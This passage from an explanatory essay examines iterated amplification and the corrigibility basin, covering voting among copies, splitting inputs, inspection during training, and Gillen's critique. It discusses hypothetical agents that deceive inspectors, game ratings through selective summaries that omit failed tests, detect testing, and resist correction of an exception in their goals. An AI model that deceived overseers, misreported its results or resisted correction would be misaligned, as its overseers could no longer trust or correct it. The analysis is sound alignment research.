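2. C already contains everything an AI needs to know about human values, so it carries over but the induction does nothing.
3. C carries over and the induction does some work, but C is too narrow to define a good final agent.
4. C carries over and the result is good, but only one or two rounds were really necessary.

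The rule "never assert a falsehood" illustrates the third outcome. Even if every round preserved it perfectly, the last agent could still report two passed tests and leave out eight failures. For the fourth outcome, Armstrong imagined people using a few levels of higher intelligence, under tight constraints, to solve a short list of specific problems. He thought H working with copies of A[10] might be better than any person at working out human preferences. That would count as a success for Christiano, although people don't usually present the scheme that way.

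The list states an intuition, and one reply pointed out that it assumes each agent maximises a simple utility function. Under that assumption, the first three outcomes do seem likely. But an agent could instead want to help people, know that it doesn't know how, and defer to them for many rounds before it understood their values. Every round of the induction would then matter. Christiano's concept of corrigibility is supposed to describe this kind of agent, so the list doesn't rule out corrigibility.

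Another comment described a hypothetical AI whose only flaw is that it doesn't care how much energy it uses. It starts at 1 watt and uses ten times more after each round. Nobody has a reason to object at first, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts. The same flaw does more damage as the agent becomes more capable.

The other comment was about the number of rounds. If alignment survives each round with probability 99.9%, it survives 100 rounds with probability 90% and 1,000 rounds with probability 37%. Designers could reduce the number of rounds by making each one a bigger step, but then A[n] would have to judge an A[n+1] that is much more capable than itself.

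### Five sub-answers and a vote

The agent in the earlier invented example picked the right answer on 980 of 1,000 training questions but on only 70% of the next round's harder ones. Suppose H splits a question into five smaller ones and needs all five answers to be right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, H succeeds with probability p⁵. H could also put each smaller question to three copies and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, and each answer is simply right or wrong, the majority is right with probability

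p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Who answers | Each sub-answer right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, training questions | 98% | 90% |
| One copy, harder questions | 70% | 17% |
| Three independent copies, harder questions | 78% | 30% |
| Three copies with the same proxy, harder questions | 70% | 17% |

With eleven independent copies, each sub-answer would be right 92% of the time and all five would be right 67% of the time, so H could make the answers much more accurate by using enough independent copies. But if the copies answer independently on only half of the questions and all give the same answer, right or wrong, on the other half, no number of votes can raise a sub-answer's accuracy above 85%.

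There is little reason to assume that copies of one network make independent errors. Random choices while writing and different instructions from H will lead them to make some different mistakes, but they share everything they learned in training. Distillation removed the errors Möhn planted, which makes sense if those errors were scattered, but the errors from a learned proxy aren't scattered. H could add models from other developers, but if they learned from similar text and ratings, they may have learned to produce the same marks.

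The five sub-answers may not be independent either. If the proxy spoils all of them or none of them, H gets all five right as much as 70% of the time, compared with 17% if the errors are independent. But when the answers are wrong, they will support one another, so H won't see a conflict that could reveal the error.

Designers can test whether copies make the same mistakes by giving them questions with known answers and recording how often two copies that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. If they nearly always do, voting among copies won't help much. The result would still need to hold on questions that nobody can check.

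### Voting with discussion

Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which is more careful than a simple vote, because combining agents makes failures more common. If a team relies on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the team goes wrong almost 10% of the time. Over several rounds, failure could become almost certain.

In his procedure, three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If each agent has a probability ε of being bad, the probability that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², which is 0.03% if ε is 1%. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good agents can't tell which proposals are good, the system picks the bad agent's proposal in a third of those cases, and the overall failure rate is back to 1%. So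 the method works to the extent that good agents can recognise good proposals.

Voting among three agents also requires them to be able to settle on the same good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers can't agree on any of them, voting may never get the failure rate below 1%. For a series of actions, the agents need to share a plan, so that if the one who proposed it fails, the other two can carry on. Their abilities must be roughly balanced, since a much smarter bad agent could sway the discussion. The discussion also leaves less time for the task. Christiano thought this could plausibly work, but that if it didn't, cascading failures might well make it impossible to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

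One reader noticed that the procedure assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If an agent gets a particular question right only 10% of the time, a majority of three gets it right less than 3% of the time. A proxy creates such questions. On the 20 training questions where the better-looking answer was worse, three copies that follow the marks will all propose the worse answer and approve of one another's proposals.

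### Splitting the input

Christiano assigned such questions to a separate problem, security amplification, whose goal is to make it harder to find an input on which the agent behaves badly. His main idea was to let no copy see the whole input. In his example, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy reads each word and others combine the meanings, the system might understand the phrase without any copy reading it. An attacker would have to lead the copies into producing the phrase themselves, which should be harder.

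Splitting the work into small pieces could help with a proxy that came from H's own weakness. If polished writing impresses H, copies that each check a single claim won't see the polish. But Christiano said the method removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human, not those introduced by the learning process, such as the agent's habit of always picking the cheaper design. Splitting can also hide the fault, since a copy that reads only one sentence of a summary can't know that the summary leaves out eight failed tests.

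A critic added that the copies together can carry out any computation, so an attacker might steer the whole system even if no single copy misbehaves. Attacks on ordinary software already do this by combining harmless fragments of a program. Christiano later wrote that splitting the input this way can't work on its own.

### Inspecting the agent during training

All these repairs treat the agent as finished, but Hubinger described a version of the scheme in which the amplified team inspects the new model whenever the training target changes. The team uses tools that reveal the model's internal workings and tests it with inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The inspections have to be frequent because a model that starts deceiving people may also start hiding it. If deception is too hard to detect directly, the team could verify a simpler property that rules it out. Hubinger suggested myopia,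 which here means that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences.

Myopia does not protect against most of these proxies. For example, an agent that always recommends the cheaper design is perfectly myopic. Inspection seems more promising. Hubinger, discussing a related proposal, thought that checking a finished agent with transparency tools could quite plausibly catch an ordinary proxy but would probably miss an agent that was trying to deceive the inspectors. The check may also be impractical if training never produces a model transparent enough to pass.

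If the team finds a fault, it can discover when the fault began by checking the middle saved version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten checks are enough for 1,000 versions, as long as the fault stays once it has appeared.

Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger also described, makes the inspection part of training. As a formula, with a weight λ added here to balance the two parts:

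L(M) = distance(M, team) + λ × P(catastrophe, as the team judges it)

Training then reduces both the team's estimate of the danger and the difference between the model's answers and the team's. This constantly pushes the model to become safer, but also to look safer to the team, and it can look safer without being safer. One researcher who favoured inspecting the history of training considered making the check a condition to pass instead of a score to improve. He decided against it, partly because he thought models would need a strong push to become transparent and partly because he didn't think a pass condition would prevent much gaming.

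### Searching, proving and looking inside

Christiano's plan for corrigibility depends on adversarial training, the search for inputs on which the agent behaves unacceptably. If a bad input exists, the search has to be much more likely to find it than ordinary use is. Christiano therefore wanted to give the searcher an easier job than the agent has:

- The searcher could set signals inside the agent directly, without having to invent a realistic situation that would produce them.
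- It could share the agent's weights, so that any thinking the agent does about when to misbehave is also available to the searcher.
- It could describe a whole class of situations at once and leave out the details.

This seems quite likely to work for the cheap-design agent. The searcher has to propose a city where the cheaper design is worse, and a judge has to confirm that it is. For misleading summaries, the judge must also know what the summary left out, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

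To verify the agent, designers would run it on a range of inputs, such as every budget from one to two billion dollars, and establish that its output is acceptable for all of them. Somebody must first define "acceptable" precisely. That may be possible for a rule such as never disabling an off switch, but whether an output "leaves the reader better informed" also depends on the reader and the facts.

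Interpretability is the study of the computation inside a model. Christiano thought it might let designers see an agent reasoning about whether to turn on its users. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, keeps only what improves behaviour in training, so he expected harmful reasoning to appear only where it was tied to the machinery that makes good predictions. Designers could look for it there. But a simple proxy, such as a preference for detailed answers, involves no such reasoning. It would look like part of ordinary writing skill, and designers would have to recognise that it was earning good ratings for a bad reason.

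The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in this distinction. Its research plan includes, as an optional ingredient, a tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Such a tool might separate the two summaries of the ten tests, since the honest one looks good because it reflects the results and the selective one looks good because of what it omits. The plan also calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice. If everything worked, researchers could in principle flag reward hacking during training and train against it, though someone would still have to write the scoring function for informative answers.

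### Sending doubtful answers back to a person

H can't check every answer, but could check the ones the agent is unsure about. Hubinger noted that the agent can stand in for H during amplification, more often when it is confident. This saves H's time for the hard cases, provided the agent is unsure when it should be.

Suppose the agent gets 300 of 1,000 harder questions wrong, and H has time to check the 100 answers it doubts most. H corrects 100 errors if the agent's doubts match its errors perfectly, but only about 30 if the two are unrelated. With a proxy, H might correct even fewer, because an agent that judges answers by their detail and sources is most confident in answers with plenty of both, and some of those are misleading. H should also check a random sample of confident answers. About 30% of them would be wrong, which would show H that the agent's confidence is a poor guide to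 whether it is right. This works only where H can recognise a wrong answer.

One critic of the scheme argued that to send the right questions back, an agent must recognise questions unlike those it trained on, but each round produces new kinds of questions that nobody can sample in advance. If the agent misses even one, the error enters the next round's training. Christiano replied that the scheme mostly breaks an unfamiliar question into familiar pieces rather than handing it to a weaker agent. He agreed with the basic point, though, and thought this might well be the riskiest part of the scheme. He hoped an agent could safely be wrong about what people want as long as it treated its view as provisional and did nothing irreversible.

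### A real basin or an apparent one

This bears on whether the basin of attraction exists. One critic suspected a broad basin of agents that seem corrigible until they can turn on their users, but no broad basin of agents that really are corrigible. Christiano replied that an agent waiting to turn on people was never in the basin. He claimed only that an agent can't leave the basin by getting slightly worse, and that something distinct has to go wrong, which designers can look for. He accepted that whether they can prevent it is still an open question.

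The reply defends the idea but makes it harder to use. If a waiting agent is outside the basin by definition, designers can't tell from an agent's good behaviour whether it is inside.

Another exchange was about what it means to be almost corrigible. A defender of the basin argued that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. The critic imagined an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't let Amazonian frogs go extinct. The exception will almost never matter, so the agent might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, yet it would work to stop the supervisor from removing the exception. So how close an agent is to being corrigible has to depend on how it responds to correction, not on how often it does what people want.

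The same critic described how an agent could leave the basin without meaning to. The agent learns that its supervisor loves a friend, adopts the supervisor's attitudes, and so comes to care about the friend too. It then resolves always to help the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt the friend, an exception nobody trained it to make. The defender answered that goals can drift in any agent and that smarter agents should be better at keeping theirs stable. The critic thought the important question was whether an agent learns to keep its goals stable before or after it becomes dangerous.

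Critics have also argued that a mind can change in so many directions that it is very unlikely to be stable in all of them. If each of a million directions independently had a 99.999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 0.005%. One reply was that the directions aren't independent, and that training changes a model in relatively few ways. This fits Christiano's remark that only the likely successors have to stay in the ravine. But the changes to worry about here are the ones that training on ratings makes likely because they please the overseer.

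### When testing runs out of problems

In his December 2025 critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen accepts that developers will find and fix many faults, but he expects them to run out of detectable faults before they have solved the main problems.

His analogy is a cargo ship that must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Its engineers can test it only in a lake, where they can easily find leaks and drag. For other problems, they have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake, estimate the greatest stress that waves could cause, and make each part strong enough. If they only fix what goes wrong in the lake, the ship will sink. For an AI, the storm comes after it has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about its own aims.

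Gillen thinks machine learning makes the problem worse because developers can make a bad behaviour disappear by adding training examples, but can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. If they have only taught it to pass the test, they have also lost the evidence that the cause is still there.

One of his examples, from human psychology, fits distilled agents well. A person may behave well by imagining what a mentor would approve of, but consult the imagined mentor only when the mentor seems to know more. As the person learns, they stop consulting the mentor. An agent that learned to defer to H on questions where H knew more could likewise stop deferring over several rounds, without anybody noticing a change in any single round.

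Gillen doubted that developers could solve this by going through the change slowly and continuing to train on new problems. An agent smarter than its testers may detect when they are testing it, he argued, and new examples may again only hide the problem. He also doubted that reading a model's written reasoning would be enough, because a habit can affect what an agent does without appearing in its thoughts. He agreed that better tools improve the chances somewhat, but expected the gains to level off quickly.

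The analogy keeps H's lake the same size, but each round of Christiano's scheme trains the agent on harder questions, with a stronger team to judge the answers. This answers Gillen only if the team can judge the harder answers correctly, and a shared proxy is a reason to think it may not. Gillen's conclusion that this path is nearly guaranteed to fail is stronger than the analogy supports. He reached it by listing faults that every test would miss in several imagined AI designs. He acknowledged that such a list can exaggerate the risk, and that he doesn't fully know how future systems will work.

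### One aligned model aligning the next

The inductive argument has become more practical now that models can do alignment research. If developers align one model well enough, it can help align the next, and so on. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a step in this direction, and an outside audit provided the score.

Gillen objects that a helpful model is in much the same position as the researchers. It may sincerely want to report its flaws, but it has to guess how its aims will change under conditions it hasn't met. To prevent problems before they appear, it would have to invent a way of building AI that engineers understand much better, because small adjustments to current methods wouldn't be enough.

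That is a high standard, and a model that thinks faster than people and can run many experiments might meet it. But the argument works only if the first model is good at finding faults that people miss, whereas its developers will mostly have selected it for fixing faults that people can measure. A commenter on Christiano's work raised a related worry that a scheme that looks safe but lacks a guarantee may tempt people to deploy AI they would otherwise have held back, which could make the overall situation worse.

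### When a fault would sink the scheme

In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems*, he wrote that he wanted to learn of dealbreakers as early as possible so that he could adjust the approach or abandon it. Entrants didn't need a proof, but they had to give reasons to think that nobody would find a way around the problem, and showing that one version failed wasn't enough.

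By that standard, a single distilled agent with a proxy is weak evidence against the scheme. Designers can add cities where the cheaper design is worse, or replace a rater who likes long answers. Armstrong's objection to endless patching is fair, but it is a reason to look for a general method of finding faults, and it doesn't show that no such method exists. A fault starts to count against the scheme when every repair fails for the same reason, for instance because each one needs a judge who can already see the fault.

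Christiano also wanted the safety overhead to shrink, as a share of the total, as AI systems become more complex. He would have been pessimistic about a constant proportional overhead, even one equal to the resources the unsafe AI needs, and would have counted an overhead that grew faster than those resources as doom. Having H check a fixed share of all answers could fail this standard even if it removed every proxy. He also said he would be far more pessimistic if someone convinced him that the scheme stops working beyond some level of ability.

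A longer version of the experiment with the ten-test plans could estimate c. Designers would plant the same proxy in every copy of A[n] and run several rounds with each repair. If readers' decisions recover as the agents become more capable, the fault is repairable, at least for that kind of proxy. It would be much worse if the gap between ratings and decisions widened every round, whichever repair the designers tried and however many resources they put into it.
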